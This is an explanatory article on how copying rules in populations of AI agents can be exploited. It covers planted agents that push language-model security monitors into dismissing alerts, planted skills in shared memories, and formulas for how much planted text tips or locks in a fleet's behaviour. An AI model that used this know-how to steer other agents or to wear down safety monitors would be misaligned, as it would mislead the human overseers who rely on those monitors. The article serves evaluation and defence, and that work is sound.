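# How Copying Strategies Can Be Exploited in Populations of AI Agents

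## Copying rules and what it means to exploit one

Cultural evolution is the study of how behaviours and beliefs spread through a population whose members learn from one another. Researchers call learning from others social learning and contrast it with individual learning, in which an agent finds something out for itself. An agent that others copy is called a demonstrator. A copying rule gives the probability that a learner adopts each option, based on what it sees of its demonstrators. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman began modelling these processes mathematically in the 1970s, and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson gave several copying rules their classic form in their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*.

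The same questions now arise for fleets, meaning populations of AI agents that can read or store one another's outputs, or learn from them in training. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes a fleet that nobody planned. In June 2026, AI agents from OpenAI's evaluation system were taking timed tests, each in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). They found that a small public wiki accepted their edits and began leaving questions and answers there for one another. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards. When the agents chose where to write, what to call themselves and how to word a message, they picked each option in rough proportion to how often they saw it. This gave them a common vocabulary within a day, but it also meant that whoever wrote first on a page could set the convention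 for everyone who came later.

The exploitability of a copying rule is how far a strategic agent can use the rule to shift a population's behaviour toward its own goals, what the agent must give up to do so, and how long the shift lasts.

### Why agents copy

Finding things out for oneself takes effort and can be dangerous. In *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, Henrich and McElreath (2003) give the example of a forager who copies the neighbours instead of trying every variety of wild mushroom, and so avoids the risk of eating a poisonous one, provided the neighbours have it right. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that this benefit is not enough to explain why culture made humans so adaptable, although several researchers had thought it was.

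Rogers imagined a species, the "snerdwump", whose environment has two possible states, with one right behaviour for each. The right behaviour adds *b* to a baseline payoff *w*, and the wrong one subtracts *b*. In each generation, a shock hits the environment with probability *u*, after which both states are equally likely. Individual learners always find the right behaviour, but learning uses up a fraction *c* of the benefit, so they earn *w* + *b*(1 − *c*) whatever the others do. Copiers adopt the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. In the simplest case, copying itself does not reduce their payoff.

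What a copier earns depends on how old its information is. Any copied behaviour leads back, through a chain of copiers, to someone who learned it from the environment. If copiers make up a share *p* of the population, the chain is *t* generations long with probability *p*^(*t*−1) × (1 − *p*). The behaviour is still certain to be right if no shock has come in that time, which has probability (1 − *u*)^*t*. After a shock it is right half the time and worth nothing on average. Adding up over all chain lengths gives a copier's payoff:

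*w* + *b*(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*))

Suppose *w* and *b* both equal 1, a shock hits one in five generations, and individual learning uses up 40% of the benefit.

| Share of copiers | Average age of copied information, in generations | Copier's payoff | Individual learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | 1.80 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.67 | 1.60 |
| 62.5% | 2.7 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
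| 90% | 10 | 1.29 | 1.60 |

While copiers are rare, nearly all of them copy individual learners, so they get fresh information without having to learn it themselves. As they spread, they increasingly copy other copiers. Natural selection increases their share for as long as they earn more than individual learners, which is until they make up 62.5% of the population. Everyone then earns 1.60, the same as in a population with no copiers. The mixed population is also less accurate, because one copier in five behaves wrongly at that point, or one in eight of the whole population. What copiers save on learning exactly offsets what they lose through these mistakes.

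The result holds even when individual learners make mistakes. In *Model 18*, a simulation from Alex Mesoudi's online tutorial, individual learners are right only half the time and earn 1.3 on average. Copiers grow to about 80% of the population, and the average payoff stays around 1.3 or below. Simple refinements of the copying rule don't help much either. *Symmetric conformity functions make decision-making processes independent of the distribution of learning strategies* (Jędrzejewski and Hernández, 2024) reports that the paradox survives when copiers prefer demonstrators with high payoffs, and when they copy only individual learners. Copying does raise the average payoff if improvements accumulate over generations, as Henrich and McElreath explain, or if agents learn for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard.

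In most fleets, a developer rather than natural selection decides how much the agents copy, so we have no reason to expect a fleet to settle where copiers and individual learners do equally well. The falling payoff to copying carries over more readily, because it requires only a changing world and agents that copy other copiers without checking. Rogers's model doesn't include deception, but a copier that cannot tell fresh information from stale also cannot tell honest information from planted information. *Cognitive culture* (Rendell, Fogarty and colleagues, 2011) lists both misleading and outdated information among the risks of copying.

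### Four copying rules

Rogers's copiers follow the simplest rule, **proportional copying**, in which they adopt an option with a probability equal to its share among what they see. People seem to choose baby names this way. A model with only copying and a little invention reproduces how common names are and how quickly they go out of fashion. The agents on the wiki chose their usernames in the same way. When 20% of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers put "Scout" in their own. Proportional copying takes almost no effort, since the learner does not have to judge anything, and it lets strangers coordinate. The learner ends up exactly as accurate as the average demonstrator.

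**Majority copying** means adopting the more common option with a probability greater than its share. If two of three demonstrators use a tool, a majority copier adopts it more than two thirds of the time. Henrich and McElreath show how this can help an honest learner. Suppose each hunter in a village, judging alone, has a 60% chance of noticing that blowguns bring in slightly more game than bows. A newcomer who looks at ten hunters and does what most of them do will choose the blowgun about 75% of the time, assuming the newcomer judges alone if there is a tie. The improvement comes from averaging ten noisy judgements. McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, point out that the same averaging also reduces errors made during copying itself. This assumes that the ten hunters judged for themselves. If they copied one another, the newcomer has far fewer than ten independent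 opinions to go on.

People copy majorities in the laboratory, though not everyone does, and Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, report that people do so less than would benefit them. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed language-model agents the opinions of everyone else in the group and asked each agent for its own. Across nine models and one hundred pairs of opposing opinions, a pull towards the majority and a built-in preference for one of the two opinions governed the answers.

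A learner who can see the results of a behaviour has better evidence than one who can only count how many others use it. **Success copying** means preferring behaviours or demonstrators that show high payoffs, as when a young hunter imitates whoever brings home the most meat. An AI agent does the same when it looks up its peers' scores on a shared task and adopts the top scorer's approach. In *Model 19*, from the same tutorial as the Rogers simulation, learners look at three demonstrators who are right about half the time. Proportional and majority copiers are also right about half the time, but about 86% of success copiers end up right because they need only one correct demonstrator. The simulation gives success copiers a small penalty for working out which behaviour has the higher payoff, and it assumes that the payoffs they see are genuine. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm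 Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), a study of language-model agents, notes that success copying can produce dynamics very similar to natural selection when learners can see payoffs.

Learners often cannot see or interpret results. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) describes how people instead use **prestige copying**, a preference for demonstrators whom others attend to, defer to or credit. For example, an immigrant who does not know which farmers are good can roughly rank their skill by seeing which ones the neighbours consult, without comparing harvests. Derex and colleagues report that participants in experiments relied on prestige only when it tracked success and they had no direct information about success. For an AI agent, the cue may be a job title. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) put planted agents into a group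 of language-model security monitors and had some of the planted agents attach an expert-sounding reason, attributed to a senior analyst, to every decision. Their design separates the effect of the argument from that of the action and role, so it illustrates a status cue but does not measure the effect of the title alone.

### Exploitation and how to measure it

Copying can spread bad behaviour through a fleet of agents even when no one is exploiting it. Henrich and McElreath note that people who imitate a successful farmer cannot tell whether his success comes from how he tends his fields or from his sacrifices to the spirits, so they copy both, and useless or harmful habits spread along with the good ones. AI agents can also influence each other without anyone planning it. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports on naming games, in which agents try to agree on a label when no label is correct.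 In groups that mixed different language models, the label favoured by the stronger model took over.

Exploitation, by contrast, requires an agent that chooses what to display because others will copy it. The difference matters mostly for defence, because an exploiter can look for a way around a filter that would keep stopping an error. It matters less for measurement, because a planted agent, which promotes one option whatever it sees, can represent either an error or an exploiter. Magistrali and Shani's planted agents represent both attackers' instructions and honest agents that rely on a corrupted tool or knowledge base.

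One measure of exploitability is **how many planted agents or false signals it takes** to switch a population's behavior. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses a definition that other studies could adopt. The experiment starts with agents that agree on one convention and have memories full of past agreement, then adds a fixed share of agents that always use a rival convention. The critical value is the smallest share at which the population switches in at least half of 200 runs. For success and prestige copying, the equivalent measure is the number of false scores or false endorsements needed.

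The number of planted agents is not much use without knowing how far they shift the honest agents' behaviour. Magistrali and Shani's twelve monitors had to pass a security alert to a human or dismiss it, and the planted agents always voted to dismiss. On one borderline alert, a moderate number of planted agents raised the honest agents' probability of dismissing it by 21 percentage points on average. Magistrali and Shani separately recorded whether a group was "captured", meaning that at least three quarters of the honest agents dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row. A fleet can become much more careless without reaching such a threshold. The 21-point rise can't be assumed to hold for other fleets, because the monitors all ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and their instructions rewarded them for matching their partners.

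The remaining measure is **whether the change outlasts the exploiter**, and the results differ between experiments. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues added 35 planted agents to 50 regular ones running on Google's Gemma 3 27B, let them push one side of a dispute about gender, and then removed them. The regular agents kept the new opinion. When the dispute was about renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 planted agents made no lasting difference. Magistrali and Shani's monitors also drifted back towards their old behaviour, whether the pressure had lasted five rounds or thirty. These results are consistent with the idea that a change lasts when the majority's influence is strong compared with the agents' own preference, and fades otherwise. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues write that "small numbers" of adversarial agents can do lasting damage, but in their gender example the planted agents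 made up two fifths of the enlarged group.

### Three channels

Agents in a fleet can copy by **reading one another's outputs in context**, as part of the text they are working from. The wiki agents did this, and were influenced most by what they had read most recently and closest to where they were writing. When the page an agent was writing on favoured one wording and the recent edits elsewhere favoured another, the agent followed the page 72% of the time. An exploiter only needs access to something the agents will read, not to the models or their instructions. The text influences agents only while they can see it, but that can be a long time. The typical wiki agent was active for about two hours, and the typical page stayed up for about fifteen days before the moderator deleted it.

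Other fleets keep **shared memories or skill libraries**. In *OpenKAGE* (2026), each agent plays in its own copy of Minecraft and writes what it has learned into a graph that all the agents search when they plan their day. Written observations go through a merging step every few days, but skills, which are pieces of executable code, enter the shared graph immediately and unchanged. This spreads good techniques efficiently, but it would also spread a planted skill to every agent that retrieved it. The copying rule here depends largely on the search function, since an agent can copy only what the search returns.

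The third channel is **training on peers' outputs**. A developer collects outputs from some agents and trains others to produce similar ones by adjusting their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The copying rule is how the developer chooses the data. Keeping every transcript amounts to proportional copying, and keeping only those with high scores amounts to success copying. To remove a copied behavior after training, the developer has to train the model again or go back to an earlier version, because there is no page or library entry to delete.

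### The order of an assessment

Someone evaluating a fleet can work in four steps: measure, predict, test and protect. The first step is to measure the fleet's response curve, which plots the probability that an agent adopts an option against the share of others it sees choosing it. The evaluator then puts the curve into a model of who sees whom to predict what effect a given number of planted agents would have. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) found that simulated populations followed such predictions closely, and suggests making them before deployment. Its evidence comes from one language model, one prompt and four social-media posts, with agents that had no memory and could not see who had shared what.

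A prediction has to be made before the test. Magistrali and Shani recorded their predictions before running the attacks, using only logs from periods without planted agents. With two planted agents among twelve, they predicted that the honest agents would dismiss the alert with probability 0.599, and measured 0.606. With five, they predicted 0.680 and measured 0.685.

Protection comes last because a safeguard changes what agents see or how they respond to it, so the old curve no longer applies. On the alert where planted agents had gained 21 points, Magistrali and Shani let the honest agents see one another's reasons, and the average gain disappeared. In a longer run on another alert, the planted agents still captured groups that could see those reasons.

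## Measuring how a fleet copies

Measuring a copying rule requires a record of what each agent saw and what it did next, but a log of outputs includes only what it did. For each decision, the log also needs the options open to the agent, the peers' text in its context, and any scores or names attached to that text. It should include the task and the language model too, because agents that share either often make similar choices without copying.

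McElreath, Bell and colleagues (2008), in *Beyond existence and aiming outside the laboratory*, recorded which facts people looked at before making a choice. In their experiment, 163 students played farmers, choosing between wheat and potatoes over sixty seasons in groups of four to seven. The neighbours' crops and yields were hidden in boxes on the screen that opened only when a player moved the mouse over them. An AI agent's context gives similar information more easily. But as *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) points out, the code shows what information reaches an agent, not what the agent uses. Finding that out requires changing the information and seeing whether the choice changes.

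### Drawing the response curve

The quickest way to measure an agent's response curve is to prompt it directly. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), the prompt presents a claim and tells the agent how many of its ten peers have accepted it as true and that the rest have not given an opinion. The agent must answer ADOPT or DECLINE, and the researchers calculate the probability of each answer from the scores the language model gives to the first token of each word. Eleven prompts, from zero peers to ten, give the whole curve. If a developer doesn't expose those scores, the evaluator can repeat each prompt and count the answers. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* used 200 repetitions per point, which leaves a sampling error of up to about seven percentage points either way.

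A proportional copier's curve lies on the diagonal, where the probability of choosing an option equals the share of peers using it. A majority copier's curve is S-shaped, below the diagonal for rare options and above it for common ones. A flat curve means the agent ignores its peers. An option's floor is the height of the curve at its left end, where nobody else uses the option. The rival option's floor is the gap between the curve and the top of the graph at the right end.

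Researchers can estimate the same curve from logs that record what each agent saw. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) does this for agents that had to agree on a colour, using a logistic regression of each agent's choice on the share of its neighbours that chose blue in the previous round. ChatGPT and Mistral Large followed their neighbours. Llama 70B responded much more weakly, and Qwen 2.5 32B switched from its starting colour only when a large majority disagreed with it.

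The naming-game study *Who Is the Influencer?* replays each agent's memory, entry by entry, up to the moment it spoke. With two labels, the fitted curve is

*P* = *m* + *w* *m*(1 − *m*)(2*m* − 1)

where *m* is a label's share of the agent's memory and *w* is the strength of majority copying. At *w* = 0 the agent copies proportionally. The estimates ran from 0.22 for the smallest Qwen 3.5 model to 3.44 for the largest Gemma 4 model, which would use a label that fills 60% of its memory 77% of the time. The regression has a separate term for repeating the last label heard, since some of that echo would otherwise pass for majority copying. Other studies fit a tanh curve, which has a similar S-shape.

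How readily an agent copies its peers depends on how many peers it has, as well as on the proportion it sees doing something. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior*, agents shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of their 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. An evaluator who measures a curve with ten peers could therefore badly underestimate how easily an agent with a hundred would follow a small minority. Content matters most when there are few peers. When one of three contacts had shared a post, agents passed it on 82% of the time if it was about the right to own a gun, and at most 23% of the time for each of three other political posts. The evaluator should test with the group sizes and kinds of content that the fleet will meet in use.

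### Separating share, payoff and standing

In ordinary logs, the share of agents using an option, its visible payoff and its users' reputation tend to rise together, because a good method scores highly, earns its users credit and spreads. An evaluator who plots adoption against share alone will therefore mistake some success or prestige copying for majority copying.

The farming experiment shows how large this mistake can be. McElreath and colleagues wrote each candidate rule as a formula for the probability of every choice, given what the player had looked at. They calculated how probable each formula made the players' 7,900 choices, and compared the formulas using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. When the formula left out the neighbours' yields, players looked like strong majority copiers. If three of four neighbours grew wheat, the copying part of the formula gave wheat a probability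 of about 98%. In the best formula, players first compared the average yields of the two crops and looked at which was more common mainly when the yields were close. The corresponding probability in that formula was about 90%.

McElreath and colleagues also ran their analysis on simulated players whose rules they knew, to check that it recovered them. Anyone fitting rules to a fleet's logs should do the same, because different rules can produce the same patterns in some data.

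With AI agents, the evaluator can also write the context. One set of prompts changes only how many peers use an option, another changes only the score beside it, and a third changes only who recommends it. *Predicting the scale limits* uses such a probe in a donation game. An agent with no information about its partner gave the partner part of its money. After a single report that the partner had kept a donation in the past, the agent gave nothing. The researchers could attribute this to the partner's identity rather than to the report's negative tone.

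Measurements should also vary the wording of messages. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how eight small language models revised their confidence in a claim after hearing a peer's confidence, using four wordings of the same message. It then used these responses in simulations of 10,000 agents. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, average confidence ended at 0.30 when peers spoke assertively and at 0.61 when they hedged, with everything else identical.

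### Agreement without copying

Agents that run on the same language model share its biases, which can produce a response curve that looks like copying even when no agent copies. Suppose that agents can see one another's choices but ignore them, and that the model's biases lead 90% of them to choose tool A on coding tasks but only 10% on writing tasks. An agent on a coding task sees A used 90% of the time and has a 90% chance of using it, while on a writing task both figures are 10%. Both points lie exactly on the diagonal, so the pooled data from the two tasks look exactly like proportional copying.

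Current models share habits strongly enough for this to matter. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, gave groups of four separate calls to one model the same irrelevant identifier and asked each call whether to take part in an activity. The calls did not communicate, yet all four chose alike in 91% of groups for GPT-6 Sol and 88% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Independent choices would have matched in 19% and 22% of groups, respectively.

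An individual baseline removes part of the problem. The evaluator also gives each agent the same task without the peers' text, and counts only the difference between the two results as social influence. Dhayalkar included 315 of these controls for each model, because the models changed their stated confidence even when no peer had spoken. In 41% of Llama 3.1 8B's updates, the new estimate fell outside the range between its own earlier estimate and the peer's, which averaging the two could not produce. But only 4% of the updates fell outside that range in the direction opposite to the model's drift when it was alone.

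A baseline doesn't help if the circumstances that shape an agent's habits also determine what it sees. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), agents chose which of four peers to observe and whether to adopt their skills. Their attention concentrated on a few peers, but the logs aren't enough to tell why, because the choice of peer, the timing and the quality of the peers' work all developed together. **Randomised exposure** breaks this link by having the evaluator randomly choose which peers' outputs go into each agent's context. Agents with the same task and habits then see different outputs, so any difference in their behaviour beyond chance comes from what they saw.

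Bellamy, McKay and colleagues (2022), in *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?*, used a related design with people. In their study, 66 demonstrators learned a game by trial and error, and 236 learners saw only the demonstrators' choices, so influence could run only from demonstrators to learners. The learners also received a signal of whether the demonstrators were playing the same version of the game, and were told how reliable it was. They adjusted to all of this information, and did especially well when following demonstrators who were reliably in the same situation. An evaluator who wants to know how agents treat their peers in production should therefore describe the peers in the test prompt exactly as the production prompt does.

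Even a randomised test can change two things at once. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) reports 448 preregistered trials on a simulated social platform, with a record of every post, vote and exposure. Agents that read a feed converged in their wording, but the feed both showed them their peers' posts and ranked those posts, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of ranking.

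### The agent wiki

The wiki of June 2026 shows that researchers can learn a lot from good logs without running an experiment. The server kept every version of every page, so De Marzo and colleagues could reconstruct what was on a page and in the list of recent edits, which they call the feed, each time an agent wrote something. They studied 1,201 usernames that had written at least once on a page about a test question, and examined how each newcomer chose a page, a username and a wording.

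**Where to write.** Agents chose pages roughly in proportion to how often each appeared in the last 100 lines of the feed, with a slope of 0.87, where 1 would be exact proportionality. Pages with many lines in the feed usually have many past authors too, so newcomers might have been following popularity rather than visibility. To separate the two, De Marzo and colleagues compared pages with similar numbers of past authors and found that a page with ten lines in the feed was eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as a page with one. The number of past authors made little difference beyond the first few when pages had similar numbers of lines.

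De Marzo and colleagues measured how well earlier names predicted the names newcomers chose. The share of a name part, such as "Helper" or "Research", among the last thirty names predicted its use by newcomers with a coefficient of 0.83, compared with 0.19 for the thirty names before those. When they compared the feed with the page where the newcomer first wrote, the page's authors predicted the choice more strongly, at 0.64 against 0.37 for the feed.

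The researchers tracked 17 conventions for wording a message, each with two competing forms, and related an agent's first use of a form to that form's share on the page.

| Kind of convention | Example | Slope | Sum of the two floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki | "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of a test | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Near-synonyms | "relay" or "bridge" | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Typographic habits | "1,234" or "1234" | 0.86 | 0.28 |

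The floors measure how much each language habit resists copying. An agent that saw only "#4" on the page wrote "R4" 5% of the time, and one that saw only "confirmed" wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. When the page differed from an agent's own earlier usage, the agent followed the page 77% of the time for near-synonyms and about half the time for the other two groups.

If the response is a straight line between the two floors, its slope should equal one minus their sum. This prediction is close to the measured slope for the coined names (0.91 predicted, 0.94 measured) and the near-synonyms (0.77 and 0.79), but not for the typographic habits (0.72 and 0.86). The gap may arise because the two measurements use somewhat different data, or because the slope pools eight habits, which can make it too steep, just as pooling coding and writing tasks can. The fitted floors are safer to rely on here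 because De Marzo and colleagues estimated them separately for each convention.

The researchers also built simple simulations from these rules. In one, newcomers copied name parts from the last thirty names and invented a new part 7% of the time. It produced 252 different name parts, compared with 256 on the wiki. Such matches show that copying is enough to explain the patterns, but other causes could have contributed. For example, agents with the same test questions tended to arrive at about the same time and had good reason to write on the same page even without copying. "OECD" became a popular name part on 20 June, but the OECD was also one of the statistics sources in the tests. The coined names are the best evidence of copying, because no task required "R4" rather than "#4" and the language model did not already tend to use either.

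De Marzo and colleagues caution that they know what was visible to an agent but not what it read, so their results describe exposure, not attention. They also note that an agent could change its username partway through, and argue that this can only weaken the copying they measured. But a name change could also strengthen it, because an agent that took a new name and kept writing in its own style on the same page would look like a newcomer copying that page.

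### What planted text does to proportional copiers

For two competing forms, De Marzo and colleagues describe an agent's response with one equation:

*P* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*r*

Here *r* is a form's share of the entries the agent sees, *P* is the probability that the agent uses that form, *a* is the form's floor and *b* is its rival's floor. One can picture the agent as following its own habit with probability *a* + *b* and otherwise copying a random entry from the page. If that picture is right, an agent that sees no peers should choose the form with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), which one can check with an individual baseline.

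The equation also predicts what an exploiter could gain. Suppose that an honest form and a planted form start out level, and that the exploiter keeps a fraction *s* of the visible text filled with the planted form. Honest agents write the rest. If a fraction *x* of their text uses the honest form, the next agents see that form in a share (1 − *s*)*x* of everything. Once they have replaced the old text with their own, the new fraction is

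*x*′ = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)(1 − *s*)*x*

The population settles when *x*′ equals *x*, which happens at

*x* = *a* / (1 − (1 − *a* − *b*)(1 − *s*))

If each form has a floor of 0.045 (the average for the wiki's coined names, assuming both forms have the same floor) and the exploiter's planted text makes up 10% of what agents see, honest agents use the honest form 0.045 / (1 − 0.91 × 0.9), or about 25%, of the time. That is half as often as they would without the planted text. With floors of 0.14, as for the typographic habits, they use it about 40% of the time.

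| Planted share of visible text | Honest form's final share, floors of 0.14 | Floors of 0.045 | No floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 45% | 0% |
| 5% | 44% | 33% | 0% |
| 10% | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 20% | 33% | 17% | 0% |

As a rule of thumb, when the floors are equal and small, an exploiter can halve the honest form's share by planting about as much text as the two floors combined. Without floors, any share of planted text eventually displaces the honest form, because nothing brings it back, though this can be slow. At 10% planted text, the honest form loses a tenth of its remaining share each time the visible text turns over completely, so it takes about seven turnovers to halve. At 1%, it takes about seventy. The speed of the decline therefore depends equally on how quickly the fleet replaces the text its agents read and on how much of that text an exploiter can write.

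Floors also determine whether, and how fast, the honest form recovers after the exploiter stops. With floors of 0.14, the honest form needs about two turnovers to regain half of what it lost. With floors of 0.045 it needs about seven, and with no floors it stays, on average, where the exploiter left it.

By the same arithmetic, the first writer matters most where floors are low. On a new page that keeps all its entries, where every writer responds to everything written so far, the first entry decides all the others if there are no floors. With floors of 0.045 each, the first writer's form makes up 88% of the page on average after thirty entries. With floors of 0.14, it makes up 71%, and its advantage keeps shrinking as writers add the rival form out of habit.

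These figures are calculated from the equation, and the wiki record contains no planting experiment that could test them. They are also based on the assumptions that all agents are alike and that agents give planted text the same weight as any other. De Marzo and colleagues argue that new things, such as procedures, names and claims about the right answer, are the easiest to plant. Their evidence for near-zero floors comes from names. An agent that can check an answer has a reason to treat it differently from a name, so a separate experiment is needed to measure whether false answers would spread as easily.

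### Copying with little regard for payoff

The agents on the wiki could see few results to compare. A July 2026 experiment by He, Kuhlman and Deng, reported in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, gave agents exact payoffs. Groups of sixteen agents searched for the highest peak in a hidden landscape on a 101-by-101 grid. In each of fifteen rounds, every agent chose a cell, learned its payoff, and saw the full history of three neighbours' choices and payoffs. All the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The game came from an earlier experiment with people, whose results served as a comparison.

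He and colleagues counted a choice as copying if it fell within three cells of a neighbour's previous choice. By this measure, the language-model agents copied 77% of the time and people 54%. The correlation between how often participants copied and how much they earned was 0.69 among people and 0.25 among the agents. He and colleagues conclude that the agents largely copied positions with little regard for their rewards.

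Shared habits complicate the first finding. In 7,677 of 7,680 cases, agents opened the game at the exact centre of the grid, before they had seen anyone else's choice. An agent that then stayed near the centre would have counted as copying. This shared starting point can't be the main explanation, because adding one sentence that told agents to start at a random cell raised the copying rate to 86%. A more serious problem is that two standard search programs the researchers tested scored 74% and 75%, although neither has a rule for imitating anyone. These programs pool all the observations they receive and estimate where the peak lies. Agents that learn from the same data end up in the same places, so a high score does not establish that an agent imitates.

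The search programs are more useful for interpreting the second finding. Their copying rates correlated with payoff at 0.87 to 0.90, so moving towards neighbours was closely tied to doing well when a program used the payoffs properly. The language-model agents moved towards their neighbours just as often but gained less from it. This is consistent with agents copying with little regard for payoffs, but a correlation across agents can't show which neighbour each agent followed or why. A direct test would keep the neighbours' positions fixed and swap the payoffs shown beside them. If the agents' choices barely changed, an exploiter would gain little from faking scores and could concentrate on being seen. The result comes from one language model and one prompt, so it gives a reason to run this test on a fleet but can't replace it.

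### Matching totals with different rules

Using a simulation's rule for predictions can be misleading, even when the simulation has been tuned until its totals match those of the real population. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, June 2026) demonstrated this with language-model agents playing a repeated cooperation game that hundreds of people had played on the same networks. Of nine models, one version of Llama 4 came closest to the human totals. Its agents reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling off, though on a regular grid they cooperated 29% of the time, compared with 37% for people.

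Individual agents behaved differently from individual people. On the grid, cooperation rates varied less than half as much among agents as among people. People's willingness to cooperate changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, following one line if they had cooperated themselves and another if they had defected. The agents' responses were often steeper and not reliably linear, and after a defection on the grid they sloped in the opposite direction from people's. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with random players, some of the totals came closer to the human ones, but the agents' rules for responding to neighbours still differed from people's.

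Two populations that behave alike under ordinary conditions can behave differently once an exploiter changes what agents see. The evaluator therefore needs to fit the copying rule to individual decisions, as Magistrali and Shani did before they made forecasts from logs without planted agents.

A response curve that pools many agents can hide the same kind of difference. Suppose each agent ignores an option until its share passes a personal threshold and always uses it after that. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the pooled curve is a straight diagonal, although no agent copies proportionally. The wiki study cannot rule this out, because its wording curves are based on each username's first use of a convention. The difference matters to an exploiter who can choose which agents to target, since agents with low thresholds are easy to win over. Asking the same agent many times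 at the same share can distinguish the two cases, because a proportional copier will sometimes pick each option, while an agent with a threshold will keep giving the same answer.

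## Copying the majority and how many planted agents it takes to tip it

When agents copy proportionally and have no floors, any steady supply of planted text eventually displaces the honest option. Majority copiers, by contrast, barely respond to a small planted minority. But once the planted share passes a tipping point, they switch to the planted option and hold it as firmly as they held the old one.

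### The classic rule and its tipping share

Boyd and Richerson's rule for majority copying gives an option's share in the next round, *p*′, from its current share *p*:

*p*′ = *p* + *Dp*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The constant *D* sets the strength of majority copying and ranges from 0 to 1. At *D* = 0, the rule reduces to proportional copying. When *D* is above 0, the added term is positive if more than half of the population uses the option and negative if less than half does, so the more common option keeps growing. With *D* = 1, an option at 60% rises to about 65% in one round. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* shows, with a slightly different formula, that even weak majority copying eventually spreads the more common option to the whole population.

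Under this rule, each learner looks at three random demonstrators. According to the table of cases in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, a learner that sees two of the three using an option adopts it with probability 2/3 + *D*/3. At *D* = 1, the learner always does what most of the three do.

Now suppose that planted agents supply a share *f* of what everyone sees, and that a share *x* of the honest agents use the original option. That option's visible share is *v* = (1 − *f*)*x*, and the honest agents respond to it:

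*x*′ = *v* + *Dv*(1 − *v*)(2*v* − 1)

The population settles when *x*′ equals *x*, which is *v*/(1 − *f*). Substituting this and dividing by *v* gives

*f*/(1 − *f*) = *D*(1 − *v*)(2*v* − 1)

The left side is the number of planted agents per honest agent, if all of them are equally visible. The right side is largest at *v* = 3/4, where it equals *D*/8. If there are more planted agents than that, the equation has no solution, and the honest agents abandon the original option completely. The tipping share is therefore

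*f* = *D*/(8 + *D*)

For *D* = 1 this is 1/9, or one planted agent for every eight honest ones. For *D* = 0.5 it is about 6%. The table shows what happens at *D* = 1 when every honest agent starts with the original option.

| Planted share of what agents see | Honest agents still using the original option in the end | Rounds until fewer than half use it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | never |
| 10% | 93% | never |
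| 12% | 0% | 26 |
| 15% | 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 0% | 5 |

Just above the tipping share, the collapse is slow. When 12% of the agents are planted, four fifths of the honest agents still use the original option after fourteen rounds, so a fleet that is going to tip could easily pass a short test.

The tipping share is higher when agents see more of the population. *Conformity in mate choice* points out that Boyd and Richerson's rule cannot produce a very steep response around one half, because three demonstrators are too few to show reliably which option is in the majority. Agents that follow the majority of five random demonstrators tip at about 17%, while agents that see everyone and always follow the majority tip at 50%. The naming-game study in the previous section fitted the same formula. As a rough guide, its lowest and highest fitted strengths correspond to tipping shares of 3% and 29% if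 the formula's probabilities are capped at 1.

A test with only two options may underestimate how strongly agents follow a majority. Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016), in *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, asked people which of two to six lines was longest, showed them the answers of others in their group, and let them answer again. Majority copying was stronger when there were more lines. This makes sense because 51% agreement is close to chance with two options but is strong evidence with ten.

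### When a captured population stays captured

Once the exploiter leaves, Boyd and Richerson's rule favours whichever option is more common among the honest agents. If more than half of them still use the original option, it recovers fully. If fewer do, the population completes the switch on its own, and reversing it would take as many planted agents as the exploiter needed to cause it. Strengthening majority copying therefore raises the number of planted agents needed both to take over a population and to undo the takeover.

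**A takeover can lock in only if the response curve has a slope greater than one somewhere.** The population can hold steady only where the curve meets the diagonal, since that is where agents adopt an option exactly as often as they see it. Lock-in requires two stable states, and between them the curve must cross the diagonal from below to above, so it must be steeper than the diagonal at that crossing. A slope that steep doesn't guarantee lock-in, because a strong preference for one option can shift the whole curve until only one stable state is left.

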